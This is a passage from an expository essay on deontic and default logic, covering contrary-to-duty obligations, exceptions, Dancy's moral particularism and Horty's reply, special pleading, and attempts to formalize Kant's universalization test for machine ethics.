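2. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
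3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences are plainly consistent, and none of them follows from the others. Standard deontic logic cannot preserve both features. It offers two ways to write a conditional duty, with the O around the whole conditional or only around its second half, which gives four combinations:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
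|---|---|---|
| O(go → tell) | ¬go → O(¬tell) | The sentences contradict each other |
| O(go → tell) | O(¬go → ¬tell) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| go → O(tell) | ¬go → O(¬tell) | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| go → O(tell) | O(¬go → ¬tell) | Sentences 2 and 3 both follow from the others |

In the first row, sentences 1 and 2 imply O(tell) by combination and inheritance, while sentences 3 and 4 imply O(¬tell). The no-conflict principle rules out having both. In the second row, Jones goes in every acceptable world, so any conditional that begins "if he does not go" is true in all of them. The same reasoning would show that if he does not go, he ought to burn down his neighbours' house. In the third row, sentence 2 is true only because its first half is false.

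With conditional obligations, the sentences become O(go), O(tell / go), O(¬tell / ¬go) and ¬go. In the best worlds Jones goes and tells his neighbours, and in the best of the worlds where he stays at home he doesn't tell them. The four sentences are now consistent and independent, but Jones still needs to know whether to tell his neighbours. Van der Torre and Tan answer this using two sets of worlds. If you consider all worlds, ideally Jones tells his neighbours, which is useful for judging him. If you consider only the worlds that fit the facts, ideally he doesn't tell them, which is useful for advising him.

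Default logic can derive that Jones should not tell, but not that he violated an obligation to go. Suppose we write the first three sentences as Horty's defaults and add ¬go to the facts. The default that Jones should go contradicts this fact, so it is not binding, and the only proper scenario contains just the default that he should not tell. Since extensions include the facts, Horty's definitions also imply that Jones ought not to go. The sofa case has the same problem if we add the fact that you did not meet your friend.

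*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) labels facts and obligations separately. In its version of the example, a manager ought to review a budget, ought to submit it for approval if she reviews it, and ought not to submit it if she doesn't. To handle the duty not to submit, the logic requires obligations derived from rules to be consistent with the facts. If that requirement also covers the duty to review, that duty disappears once the manager has failed to review the budget.

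Defeasible logic allows an obligation to contradict the facts, so O(go) and ¬go can both hold. If Jones ought to go and help his neighbours but doesn't, the rule ¬go ⇒ O(¬tell) implies that he ought not to tell them he is coming. The rule go ⇒ O(tell) does not apply to him. It also doesn't apply to a man who intends to go but has not yet set off, even though he should tell his neighbours before he leaves. You could write O(go) ⇒ O(tell) instead, but this rule also applies to Jones, so someone has to rank the rule against telling above it.

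*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* lists half a dozen earlier remedies and objects that people deal with such cases easily, so a logical solution should be simple too. Chisholm's example contains a violation but no exception, so a logic can handle it perfectly and still fail on the cottage example.

### One ordering for exceptions and another for violations

Van der Torre and Tan rank possible situations separately by how normal and how ideal they are. At first, all situations are equal in both respects. When you add a rule that p ought normally to be done if a holds, you take the most normal situations in which a holds and rank those with p as more ideal than those without it. If an earlier rule ranked them the other way, you first mark the situations with a as exceptional and undo the earlier ranking among them.

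At the cottage, the ban ranks every situation without a fence above every situation with one. The colour rule ranks white fences above green ones but leaves both below having no fence, so it doesn't conflict with the ban and creates no exception. The dog rule does conflict with the ban, because it ranks having a fence above having none when there is a dog. Situations with a dog therefore become an exception, in which the dog rule's ranking replaces the ban's.

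The owner has violated a rule if she has ruled out a better situation that was at least as normal, keeping fixed whatever she could not control. If she has a white fence and no dog, she has ruled out having no fence, which was better and equally normal, so she has violated the ban on fences. If she has a dog, the only alternative is a dog without a fence, which is worse, so there is no violation. Van der Torre and Tan say that the dog exception cancels the ban, whereas the ban is only "overshadowed" by the rule about the fence's colour.

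Their own version of the cottage has a cliff beside it instead of a dog. The owner can't control the cliff, but most dog owners chose to have a dog. If we count the dog as a choice, then a cottage with neither a dog nor a fence would have been both better and more normal, and the owner who fences in her dog has violated the ban. So the logic gives the right answer only if we first decide to treat the dog's presence as given.

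The order of the rules also matters, so the logic tries every order and accepts only conclusions that hold in all the orders that preserve every rule. For the three rules of the cottage, these are the three orders, out of six, in which the dog rule comes after the ban. If the colour rule comes last, it compares only the most normal fences, those without dogs, so it doesn't follow that a dog owner's fence must be white. Van der Torre and Tan avoid this in one version of their example by making the exception require a white fence. Trying every order is also slow, since ten rules have more than 3.6 million orders.

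Their solution suits the cottage example better than the canal example, because a dog cancels the ban entirely, whereas your promise still has some force while you are pulling the child out. They distinguish these two kinds of defeat, but leave open how to combine exceptions that cancel a duty with duties of different strengths. If two unconditional duties conflict directly and neither is more specific than the other, every statement follows, as in standard deontic logic.

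### Chains of reparation

In defeasible logic, Governatori and colleagues use an operator, ⊗, that joins an obligation to a second one that repairs its violation:

promised ⇒ O(meet) ⊗ O(apologize)

You prove O(meet) in the usual way. To prove O(apologize), you need that proof and the fact that you did not meet your friend. The chain can continue, for instance with a duty to send flowers if you don't apologize either.

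The chain gives the right result for all three stories about the café. On the sofa, O(meet) holds and you violate it, so you ought to apologize. At the canal and after the phone call, you cannot prove O(meet), so the chain never reaches the apology. An ordinary rule, "if you promised and did not meet your friend, apologize", would require an apology in all three cases. (You still owe your friend an explanation for the canal, which needs a rule of its own.)

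For the cottage, we can write the ban and the colour rule as

⇒ O(¬fence) ⊗ O(white)

and rank the dog rule above the chain. If there is a fence and no dog, the ban holds, the owner has violated it, and she ought to have a white fence. If the fence is white, she has repaired the violation, and if it is green, she has not. If there is a dog, the dog rule defeats the ban and the owner has violated nothing. But she may then paint her fence green, because the duty to have a white one depended on a violation. If the regulations are meant to cover every fence, we need the ordinary rule fence ⇒ O(white) instead. This rule leaves the ban in force, since defeasible logic sees no conflict between "white" and ¬fence.

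One can also doubt whether white paint repairs anything, since the neighbours may still want the fence taken down. Chains suit arrangements in which the second duty makes up for breaking the first, as when a debtor pays interest on a late payment. Van der Torre and Tan note that the parties to an electronic contract usually prefer to treat a violation as a disruption to be repaired rather than as a breach of the contract. If we wrote Forrester's duties as a chain, killing Jones gently would count as making amends for killing him, so an ordinary rule would be better there too.

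### Ranking outcomes by the rules they break

Delgrande asks which outcome is best given the facts, and leaves aside which obligations follow from which others. For each possible situation, he collects the rules that it breaks, but leaves out any rule that a more specific, conflicting rule overrides in that situation. One situation is at least as good as another if every rule on its list is also on the other's list. Delgrande doesn't discuss the cottage, but his definitions give these lists:

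| | No fence | White fence | Green fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | None | Ban | Ban, colour rule |
| Dog | Dog rule | None | Colour rule |

With a dog, the best outcome is a white fence. Without a dog, the best outcome is having no fence, and a white fence is better than a green one. A white fence without a dog still has the ban on its list of violations, so the violation remains visible. A dog owner's fence also has to be white, which neither the chain nor van der Torre and Tan's method could guarantee.

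In the table, the situation with a dog and a white fence also has the same empty list as the one with neither a dog nor a fence. But in the usual semantics for conditional obligation, the ban and the dog rule imply that you ought not to have a dog. If one of the best worlds contained a dog, it would also be one of the best worlds with a dog, so by the dog rule it would contain a fence. But by the ban, none of the best worlds contains a fence. Parent calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception", because the logic forbids the dog merely for being an exception.

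Delgrande's results depend on how one writes the colour rule. The table assumes that the rule requires "white", which is logically consistent with "no fence". If the rule instead requires "a white fence", it contradicts the ban, and because its condition is narrower, it overrides the ban whenever there is a fence. "Ban" then disappears from the top row of the table, and a white fence without a dog becomes as good as no fence.

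The method can also express permissions, which would suit the dog rule better in most villages. To permit a fence if there is a dog, Delgrande would write "if there is a dog and a fence, there must be a fence". Nobody can break this rule, but it still overrides the ban, so a dog owner may have a white fence or none.

A bigger problem arises when you don't know whether there is a dog. There are then two best outcomes, and only one of them has no fence, so it doesn't follow that there should be no fence. Parent objects that the general obligation has disappeared, which makes it hard to check whether anyone has complied with it. In Delgrande's own opening example, someone eating out on a Thursday should not eat with her hands unless she is eating pizza. He says the best outcome is for her not to use her hands, but under his definitions this follows only if you add that she is not eating pizza.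 One of the main reasons for giving up classical logic was to avoid having to establish that there are no exceptions.

### A test for contrary-to-duty rules

Parent's semantics, from April 2026, keeps Delgrande's lists but changes the definition of overriding. One rule overrides another if

1. you cannot fulfil both,
2. its condition is strictly more specific, and
3. its condition is compatible with fulfilling the other rule.

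The third clause goes back to work by Tan and van der Torre in 1995. The dog rule can override the ban because having a dog is compatible with having no fence, whereas the colour rule cannot because it applies only when there is a fence. The clause works even if the colour rule requires "a white fence", because it tests only the rule's condition. It also prevents "kill gently" from overriding "do not kill".

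The lists now rank situations by how ideal they are. Separate statements about what is normally true provide a second ranking, by how normal the situations are. The two rankings follow different principles. A cottage with a dog is less normal than one without, but it may be equally ideal.

To check whether p is obligatory given a, we compare the most normal situations with a and p to the most normal ones with a but not p. p is obligatory if the first group contains a situation that none in the second group equals or betters. Suppose we add that there is normally no dog. Then the most normal situation without a fence has an empty list, and all the most normal ones with a fence break the ban. So there ought to be no fence, even if we don't know whether there is a dog. If we learn that there is a dog, we compare only situations with dogs, and the obligation no longer follows. There is also no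 duty not to have a dog, since a situation with a dog and a white fence has an empty list too.

This is the most complete treatment of the cottage example, but it requires someone to add the assumption that there is normally no dog. In a village where most cottages have dogs, that assumption would be statistically false, though the ban would still be the general rule. One could instead read "normally" as describing the situation the regulations start from, which is close to Parent's usage, but then the word has little to do with what is usual.

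The semantics also recognizes only exceptions that are more specific than the rule, so it cannot give the child priority over the appointment. It can represent a conflict between duties without explosion, but it doesn't resolve it. Parent leaves ranking obligations by strength to future work.

### Keeping a promise and apologizing for breaking it

Keeping broken obligations in force has an odd result, which Prakken and Sergot called the pragmatic oddity. If you stay on the sofa instead of meeting your friend, you ought both to meet her and to apologize for not meeting her.

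Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo (2021), in *A Defeasible Deontic Logic for Pragmatic Oddity*, see nothing wrong with having both obligations at once. They locate the oddity in the principle of combination, which turns the two obligations into one:

O(meet ∧ apologize for not meeting)

Nobody could fulfil this. If you meet your friend, there is nothing to apologize for, and if you apologize sincerely, you didn't meet her.

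Giving up combination, the simplest repair, would block conclusions that seem reasonable, such as that you ought to bring both bread and wine if you have promised to bring each. Most earlier work divides obligations into classes and combines only those from the same class. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo propose instead to combine two obligations only if each is independent of the violation of the other. The promises about bread and wine meet this condition. So do an apology you owe Ben for last week and an appointment with Ann today, because you owe Ben the apology whether or not you miss the appointment. The duty to meet your friend and the duty to apologize for not doing so don't combine, because the second depends on your having violated the first.

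Defeasible logic suits this test because it derives each conclusion step by step from facts and rules, so one can check whether any step required a violation. The test adds work, but the computation remains feasible. Van der Torre and Tan offer another solution that uses two sets of worlds. In the ideal among all worlds, you keep the promise and do not apologize. In the ideal among worlds that fit the facts, you apologize. Neither ideal includes both keeping the promise and apologizing.

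The new test can be too strict if the duties are encoded carelessly. Suppose you promised to return a book by Friday, and it is now Sunday. You ought to return the book and apologize, and you can do both. But if the single sentence "return the book" stands for both what you promised and what you should do now, the two duties won't combine, because the duty to apologize depends on a violation of the duty to return the book. The encoding needs separate sentences for returning the book by Friday and returning it late, and a rule that requires you to return it late if you didn't return it by Friday. The duty to return the book late and the duty to apologize then both depend on the missed deadline, but neither depends on a violation of the other, so you ought to do both.

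## Whether defaults can serve as moral principles

Every logic described so far has some version of the rule that if you promised to meet your friend, you should meet her, and each allows exceptions. Calling this rule a moral principle might mean any of three things. It might mean that keeping a promise is usually right. It might mean that a promise always counts in favour of doing what you promised, though other considerations may count for more. Or it might mean that you ought to keep your promises unless an exception applies, even though the rule doesn't list all the exceptions.

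If the rule that you should keep promises only describes what is usually right, its truth depends on which promises people happen to make. In a town where swindlers extract most of the promises, it may usually be right to break them, but an honest promise is as binding there as anywhere else. The description also can't explain what you still owe a friend after you break a promise to meet them at a café in order to rescue a child. If it is right to keep 95 promises out of 100, and yours is one of the other five, that doesn't settle whether you owe your friend an explanation or an apology. The description may be a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't give you a reason to go to the café.

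The other two readings are more promising. A contributory principle states only what counts for or against an act. A hedged principle states what you ought to do, but includes an "unless" clause.

### Contributory and hedged principles

Philosophers usually treat the contributory and hedged views of moral principles as rivals. On the contributory view, keeping your promise really does conflict with saving the drowning child, and saving the child matters more. On the hedged view, the conflict is only apparent, because the principle about promises doesn't apply when a child is drowning. In *Moral Principles*, Aleks Knoks (2021) builds a formal model of each view and finds them closer than they look.

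His contributory rules are ranked defaults, much like Horty's. A rule loses if the facts trigger a conflicting rule that is at least as strong, and what you ought to do follows from the triggered rules that don't lose. His hedged rules have no ranking. Instead, each rule has its own list of exceptions:

- promised → O(meet), unless drowning
- drowning → O(rescue)

In both models you ought to save the child, and it doesn't follow that you ought to meet your friend.

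Knoks gives a procedure for translating between ranked rules and hedged rules, which list their own exceptions. To replace a ranking with hedges, the procedure adds to each rule's exceptions the premises of every conflicting rule that is at least as strong. To go back, it removes from each rule's list any exceptions that are also premises of conflicting rules, and ranks those conflicting rules at least as high as the rule being edited. The translation preserves the reasons, which reasons defeat which, and what you ought to do. It loses only rankings that make no difference, such as whether gratitude outranks punctuality when you can be both grateful and punctual.

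This equivalence covers only hedged rules in which every exception is the premise of a conflicting rule. The two views differ over promises extracted by threats. If a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, then a promise made under threat does too, and you need a stronger rule against keeping such promises. Most people would say instead that the promise doesn't count at all, and a hedged rule can list the threat as an exception. Knoks therefore adds a mixed model, in which a promise counts in favour of keeping it unless it was made under threat.

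A purely hedged rule puts "drowning" and "threatened" on the same list, although the promise keeps some force in one case and none in the other. Knoks separates them by checking whether the exception is also the premise of a conflicting rule. "Drowning" is, so the child outweighs the promise. "Threatened" is not, so the threat undercuts it. (His first definition of a reason in the hedged model skips this check, and would count even a promise made under threat as a reason. The equivalence with the mixed model needs the check.)

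The check fails if a single fact both outweighs and undercuts a reason. Knoks thinks that a clear case of this would favour the mixed view, but he finds only controversial ones. In one, an infallible oracle tells you that a red-looking object is blue, which might both outweigh and undercut the evidence of your eyes. There may be a more ordinary case. Suppose you have promised to visit a friend, and she phones to ask you to stay away because she wants to be alone. Her request releases you from the promise and is also a reason not to go. The mixed model can record both effects. In the hedged model, the request is the premise of a conflicting rule, so it seems only to outweigh your promise, which wrongly suggests that you owe her an explanation for staying away. The hedged model could avoid this by splitting the call into a release and a request, but someone has to see that the split is necessary.

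Knoks acknowledges that these models are very simple. Only facts can trigger a rule, so the models cannot represent Corporal O'Reilly's orders, in which obeying one order brings another into force. Knoks also assumes that any two conflicting rules are ranked, even if only as equals, and this may not be true for Sartre's student.

### Dancy's argument against principles

A contributory principle about promises requires every promise to count in favour of keeping it. Ross accepted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* classes him as a generalist about prima facie duty, who believes in principles at that level, and as a particularist about overall duty, who doesn't. Jonathan Dancy is a particularist about both. His argument, as he presents it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, has roughly these steps:

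1. A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against the act, in another.
2. So no feature has a fixed moral direction.
3. A moral principle would have to specify a feature with a fixed direction.
4. So morality does not rest on principles.

Dancy calls the first step the holism of reasons, and thinks it is true of reasons in general. If something looks red to you, you normally have a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. You then have no reason at all to believe it is red, not even an outweighed one. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal is often a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if you want to protest against a law that interferes in private life. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate,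 but that is no reason to do it.

Dancy's example about promises is less convincing. Suppose you have promised not to keep your next three promises, and then you promise to meet a friend. He offers this as a case in which a promise might be no reason to do what you promised, or even a reason not to. But one could also say that your promise to your friend counts in favour of going, because you gave her your word, and against going, because it is one of the three you promised not to keep. One can also doubt whether anyone can bind himself to break his word to other people.

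Even if all the examples work, the second step doesn't follow from the first, since some features might vary while others stay fixed. Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, calls this combination weak particularism. Ross's distinction between basic and derived duties also allows for it. In Dancy's illustration, the fact that his son Hugh is expecting him in London gives him a reason to go only on some occasions, for instance when he has promised to. The promise might always give him a reason to go, even though Hugh's expectation doesn't.

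Dancy allows that a few features may have a fixed direction. But he concludes that moral thought doesn't depend on having enough of them, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to explain how we could identify them. According to Ross, we see that a promise matters in one case and realize at once that promises always matter. The usual defense is that a feature matters in a particular case if it would settle the question were it the only relevant feature. But any feature passes that test, because the test already assumes the feature is relevant. If we remove the word "relevant", we have to imagine an act that is kind and has no other features, which makes no sense. Dancy compares this to measuring a football player's contribution by asking what would have happened if nobody else had been on the field. This is a good objection to the test, but it doesn't show that promises ever count for nothing.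 To show that, he has to rely on the examples.

A generalist can respond by adding conditions to the principle, so that it becomes "you have a reason to act if you promised to, the act isn't immoral, and nobody forced you to promise." Dancy replies that these conditions taken together are no longer a reason. Your promise is a reason to meet your friend. The absence of threats is an enabling condition, without which the promise would not have been a reason, but it is not a further reason to meet her. The combined conditions only guarantee that there is a reason among them, and Dancy sees no need for reasons to have such a guarantee.

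Default logic already separates reasons from the conditions under which they count. Reiter's rule about promises puts the absence of a release in the justification, not the premise, and for Horty only the premise is a reason. So a generalist who puts exceptions in a default's justification avoids Dancy's objection that she has confused reasons with these conditions.

### Horty's reply

Horty replies that reasons can vary from case to case even if the rules stay the same, because one default can exclude another. Your promise, for example, is a reason before your friend's phone call but not after it. Horty applied his logic to Dancy's argument in an earlier paper, also called *Reasons as Defaults* (2007).

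Exclusion can also represent a reason that changes direction. Take Dancy's example about the law, and let "intrusive" mean that the law in question interferes in private life:

1. illegal → refrain
2. intrusive → Out(d₁)
3. illegal → ¬refrain
4. ⊤ → Out(d₃)
5. intrusive → Out(d₄)

The same five defaults can make illegality a reason against an action or a reason for it. If you are thinking of parking where it is illegal, default 4 excludes default 3. The only proper scenario contains defaults 1 and 4, so the illegality is a reason to refrain. If the law is intrusive, default 2 excludes default 1, and default 5 excludes default 4, which restores default 3. The illegality is then the whole reason to go ahead, as Dancy would want, because the intrusiveness of the law appears only in rules about other rules.

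If defaults count as principles, Dancy's third step is false, because the feature in a default's premise need not count the same way in every case. In a review of Horty's 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*, Richmond Thomason describes the resulting position as more moderate than Dancy's.

A particularist can answer that defaults of this kind aren't moral principles in the sense at issue. Dancy defines a contributory principle as one that specifies a feature that always makes the same contribution, and "illegal → refrain" doesn't specify such a feature. On this definition, Horty has conceded the particularist's point about principles, and his defaults are something else.

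This dispute is partly about what the word "principle" means. Few people who teach children to keep their promises mean that a promise counts in every possible case, and it would be odd to say that they therefore haven't taught a principle. But defaults also don't fit very well with Dancy's view of what a good moral judge knows. He thinks she knows a range of ways in which a feature can matter, as a competent speaker knows many uses of "and", with no basic use from which the rest depart. If a feature mattered in an earlier case, she learns that it might well matter here and that she should look. A default goes further, because if you have promised to go and find nothing unusual, you may conclude that you ought to go without first establishing that promises count in this case.

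Defaults are more practical for someone who has to decide quickly, but they carry the risk Dancy describes when he complains that generalists look at their principles instead of the case in front of them. Someone who has never met an exception to a rule may just be bad at noticing exceptions.

It is hard to do without something like defaults, though. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge (2007) point out that holism and particularism together suggest that an enormous range of considerations can be reasons for action. The colour of your friend's coat could be a reason to meet her, if it were a signal that she was in danger. Yet promises seem different from coats, because we expect an explanation when a promise doesn't count as a reason, whereas with a coat we expect one when it does. Particularists have tried to capture this difference by calling promises default reasons, which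 count unless something prevents them. McKeever and Ridge do not think this rescues particularism. If the particularist means that promises count in most cases, he is again only reporting which promises people happen to make. If he means that a promise counts unless some further fact explains why it doesn't, he seems to have accepted what is in effect Horty's rule.

Default logic leaves open whether any moral feature always counts for an act or always counts against it. If no rule ever excludes the default "unjust → refrain", injustice always counts against an act, as Ross believed. The logic allows a set of rules in which no default is ever excluded, and also one in which every default is excluded in some cases.

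### Exceptions that nobody has listed

A moral rule can have content even if nobody has listed all its exceptions. In a default theory, exceptions have to follow from the facts and the rules. If you have made a promise and nothing else in the theory applies, it follows that you should keep it. Anyone who disagrees has to produce another fact or another rule. If people could claim exceptions without giving any grounds, the rule "Keep your promises, unless there is an exception" would be empty, because it would only mean that you should keep your promises except when you shouldn't.

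The charge has more force when people are free to add rules. If someone claims that you should do whatever men in hats tell you, and adds an exception each time this turns out badly, no bad result will refute him. Thomason asks how one can distinguish evidence against a default from an exception to it, and isn't sure that anyone has a good answer. He is discussing defaults about what is typical, which people have to learn from experience, but his question applies to moral rules too.

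One partial answer is to delete the rule and see which conclusions you lose. Without the rule about promises, it no longer follows that you should go to the café on an ordinary day, whereas deleting the rule about hats loses no sensible verdict, because whenever it is a good idea to do what the man says, there is some other reason to do it. It also helps to ask whether the exceptions come from independent duties. A drowning child is an exception to the rule about promises because there is a duty to rescue, which also binds people who have promised nothing. If all exceptions were of this kind, as in the hedges that match Knoks's contributory rules, nobody could invent an exception without also accepting a new duty.

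Exceptions that undercut a rule do not have this safeguard. Compare these two:

- released → Out(d₁)
- reluctant → Out(d₁)

Here d₁ is the default about promises, and "reluctant" means you don't feel like going. Both rules have the same form, and either one removes the force of your promise. If you add the rule about reluctance, staying on the sofa is no longer a violation and you have nothing to apologize for. No definition in Horty's logic rules this out.

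This makes special pleading look respectable. Dancy distinguishes special pleading from backsliding, in which you admit that an act is wrong and do it anyway. Special pleaders agree that the act would be wrong for most people but make an exception for themselves. They misjudge their duty, so more willpower would not help them.

Kantian constructivists hold that a defeater needs a public justification, one that the other people involved could accept. A friend you had promised to meet could accept that anyone may miss an appointment to save a drowning child, since she would want the same freedom and might one day need rescuing herself. She could not accept that anyone who feels reluctant may stay at home, because she could not rely on a promise made on those terms. A person who exempts only himself is even harder to justify, since the exception benefits him only while others keep the rule.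 On this view, any particular duty can have exceptions, but they must always be justifiable to others.

This answers special pleading better than anything in the logics themselves, but it cannot be applied mechanically. People sometimes reject fair exceptions because they would lose by them, so one has to use moral judgment to decide what they could reasonably accept. A special pleader can also describe his situation so narrowly that an apparently general exception covers nobody else, a problem that also affects Kant's test of maxims.

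Justifying a decision doesn't necessarily require strict principles. Suppose a teacher accepts an essay late because the pupil's father has just died, and another pupil, whose essay was late because of a football match, complains. Dancy describes several standards for treating similar cases differently. The most lenient requires only that some relevant difference exist, even if the teacher doesn't know what it is. A stricter standard requires her to name the difference, and the strictest requires her to state a principle that covers all similar cases. The most lenient standard would allow special pleading, because a special pleader can always claim that there is a difference. The strictest would rule out many decent decisions, since the teacher probably can't say exactly which losses excuse which delays.

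If she writes her exception as a default, she has to name the difference, and the default will also apply to the next bereaved pupil. She may still refuse that pupil more time, perhaps because the death was two years ago, but she then has to give a reason, which the pupil can dispute.

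## Kant's universalization test in a machine

In all the logics described so far, somebody has to supply the rules and the exceptions. Immanuel Kant thought that a single principle, the categorical imperative, was enough to tell right from wrong. If a machine could apply this principle, its programmers might not have to write down that promises are binding or that reluctance is no excuse. They would only have to give it facts about how the world works, and it could derive the duties itself.

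Kant stated the principle in several ways. The first, the Formula of Universal Law, is that you should act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the agent's own principle of action, which states what she will do and for what purpose. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson 2026) adapts Kant's example of a false promise. Karli wants money to travel and is thinking of getting it from her friend Jan by promising to pay it back, which she does not intend to do. Her maxim is "I will make a false promise in order to have money to travel".

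Karli tests this maxim by imagining a world in which everybody acts on it and she does too. If she cannot will both things without contradiction, she must not act on it. The test does not depend on whether she would enjoy living in such a world. Olson notes that this distinguishes it from the Golden Rule, which depends on what you would want other people to do.

### Three readings of "contradiction"

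Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant had in mind. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if nobody could perform the act in a world where everyone acted on it. If everyone who needed money made false promises, the practice of promising would die out, and then nobody could make a false promise. This reading works for acts that depend on a convention, but it has trouble with killing, which doesn't depend on one, because a world in which everybody murders is horrible but conceivable.

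The teleological reading starts from purposes that all rational agents have by nature, such as happiness. A maxim fails if its universal version conflicts with those purposes. Murder fails this test, but only if we already accept that we have such purposes.

Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did it. If everyone made false promises, Jan would not believe Karli, and Karli would not get her money. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh 2022) explains how Korsgaard extends this reading to killing. Suppose a mother kills her crying children to get some sleep. If all mothers did this, her own mother might have killed her as an infant, so she could not count on being alive to sleep. The verdict is right, but the explanation seems to concern the mother's security more than the children.

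Olson and Singh both adopt the practical reading. It also suits a computer best, because it makes the test a causal question of whether a certain means would still lead to a certain end.

### Powers's three models

Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian machine*, considered three models of such a test. The first, which he calls mere consistency, involves straightforward deductions of actions from facts. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), he had described a machine that sorts acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking whether their maxims are consistent. He worried that this test might be vacuous because it would forbid only obviously contradictory maxims.

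A maxim of keeping all your promises and breaking some of them obviously contradicts itself, so it fails the test. "Everyone who needs money makes a false promise" leads to a contradiction only if you add that lenders would notice, stop believing borrowers, and give them nothing. Powers suggested adding subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules. But then the verdict depends on these rules, and rules about how people behave usually have exceptions. For example, lenders turn away people they distrust, but a fond uncle may still lend to a nephew he distrusts.

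Powers's second model therefore uses nonmonotonic logic and research on commonsense reasoning, and he cites Reiter's paper on default logic. Such a program could assume that a lender believes a borrower unless it had information to the contrary.

The third model, coherency, treats moral deliberation as something like belief revision, the study of how to accept a new belief without contradicting the old ones. In belief revision the beliefs themselves change, whereas default reasoning keeps the same rules and changes only the conclusions. An agent considering a new maxim, for example, might work out which of her existing commitments she would have to give up to adopt it.

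These are sketches of a research programme. Bentzen and Lindner (2018) remark in *A Formalization of Kant’s Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* that Powers gave no details of a formalization or a program, and that formalizing the first formulation was in effect still an open problem.

### Olson's proof about the false promise

Olson's logic is one of the few attempts to solve that problem. In slightly simplified notation, Karli's maxim is

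For(FalsePromise(karli, jan), Money(karli))

which means that Karli makes Jan a false promise in order to have travel money. To turn the maxim into a universal law, Olson replaces Karli, and anyone else named in the purpose, with "everyone", and replaces other people named in the act with "someone". Writing ∀ for "every" and ∃ for "some", this gives

∀x (Wills(x, Money(x)) → ∃y FalsePromise(x, y))

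Under this law, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. If Jan were not replaced by "someone", every traveller would make the false promise to her.

Three of Olson's rules about rational agents matter here. If you will something, you do not will its opposite. You also will whatever follows from it. And if you act on a maxim, your act is a cause of your purpose, since otherwise it would make no sense to act for that purpose. Karli also knows three facts about her world:

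1. Somebody else wills to have travel money.
2. A promise to repay gets you travel money only if the person you promise believes it.
3. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. Given fact 1, it follows that somebody makes a false promise, so she wills this too.
2. By fact 3, she wills that nobody believes promises to repay.
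3. By fact 2, she wills that her own promise to Jan does not get her the money.
4. She also wills to act on her maxim, so she wills that her promise does get her the money.
5. Lines 3 and 4 are incompatible, because nobody wills both a thing and its opposite.

So acting on the maxim is impermissible. None of the three facts is about right or wrong, and the only moral premise is the Formula of Universal Law.

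The same method produces some exceptions that programmers would have to write into other systems. Suppose Karli plans to murder Jan, a rival candidate for a job, to get the job and keep it. In the universal version, somebody who wants the job murders Karli, so she cannot keep it, and the maxim fails. Now suppose Karli is a surgeon who cuts Jan open in an operation that Jan wants. No contradiction follows, because such operations would still save patients' lives if every surgeon performed them. A machine with the rule "do not harm" would condemn the operation until somebody added an exception for surgery.

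Olson also derives a duty to help. Suppose Karli never helps anyone because she wants more leisure. If everyone did the same, nobody would help anybody. People cannot survive without help, at least as infants, so in willing that world Karli wills that she is not alive. But she has to be alive to will anything, so Olson concludes that she ought to help somebody at some point.

The formal version of this duty is rather strange. Olson defines an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for the same purpose is impermissible, so the conclusion is literally that Karli ought to help someone in order to have leisure. *Positive duties, maxim realism and the deliberative field* objects more generally that one cannot derive positive duties from tests of this kind. It argues that such derivations move from rejecting a maxim to requiring its contradictory, and that this step relies on an objectionable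 view of what maxims are.

### Permissible unless a contradiction follows

In Olson's logic, a maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from willing both the maxim and its universal law. Olson adds a nonmonotonic rule that a maxim is impermissible by default if one cannot prove it permissible.

This rule makes a machine with fewer facts more lenient, even though it forbids anything without a proof in its favour. A maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows from it, and a machine with fewer facts can derive fewer contradictions. If we delete fact 3, line 2 of the proof fails and Karli may lie to Jan until we restore the fact. A machine with no facts about trust would permit every sort of fraud.

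As in Reiter's logic, no general method can complete the consistency check in every case, because Olson's logic includes first-order logic. A program has to stop searching at some point, and someone has to decide what it should conclude if it has found no contradiction. Treating the maxim as permissible will allow some acts whose contradictions take a long time to find, while treating it as impermissible will forbid some harmless acts.

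### What one liar would do to everyone else

Fact 3 is false in our world, where people still lend money even though some borrowers lie. Suppose we add to Karli's background knowledge that a man called Lou once made a false promise to repay a loan. Then it follows from fact 3 that nobody believes any promise to repay, and from fact 2 that no such promise gets anybody travel money.

Now suppose that Karli makes Jan an honest promise of repayment in order to have travel money. In willing this maxim, she wills that her promise gets her the money. But she also wills whatever follows from the maxim given the facts, and the facts now imply that her promise doesn't get her the money. This is a contradiction, so her honest promise is impermissible. Olson does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the premises and the rules about willing. Lou's lie is enough, without the universal law, to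 make it wrong for anyone to borrow travel money on a promise.

The result is even worse if Lou's lie worked, because the background facts then contradict each other. He got the money, so by fact 2 his lender believed him, and by fact 3 nobody, including Lou, makes false promises. No maxim would pass the test with contradictory facts. Olson requires the facts to be consistent, so the logic cannot describe a world in which facts 2 and 3 hold and even one swindler has succeeded.

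Karli's lie fails even without the universal law. In willing to make a false promise, she wills a world that contains at least one false promise, her own. By fact 3, nobody believes promises in that world, so hers fails whatever other people do.

This misses what is wrong with false promises on the practical reading. They often work, because most people are honest. Karli relies on other people's trust, which would disappear if everybody acted as she does. In the murder case, the universal law does make the difference, since killing Jan does not endanger Karli until somebody else acts on the same maxim.

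### A default about trust

We can repair the proof by replacing fact 3 with two defeasible rules:

1. promise ⇒ believed
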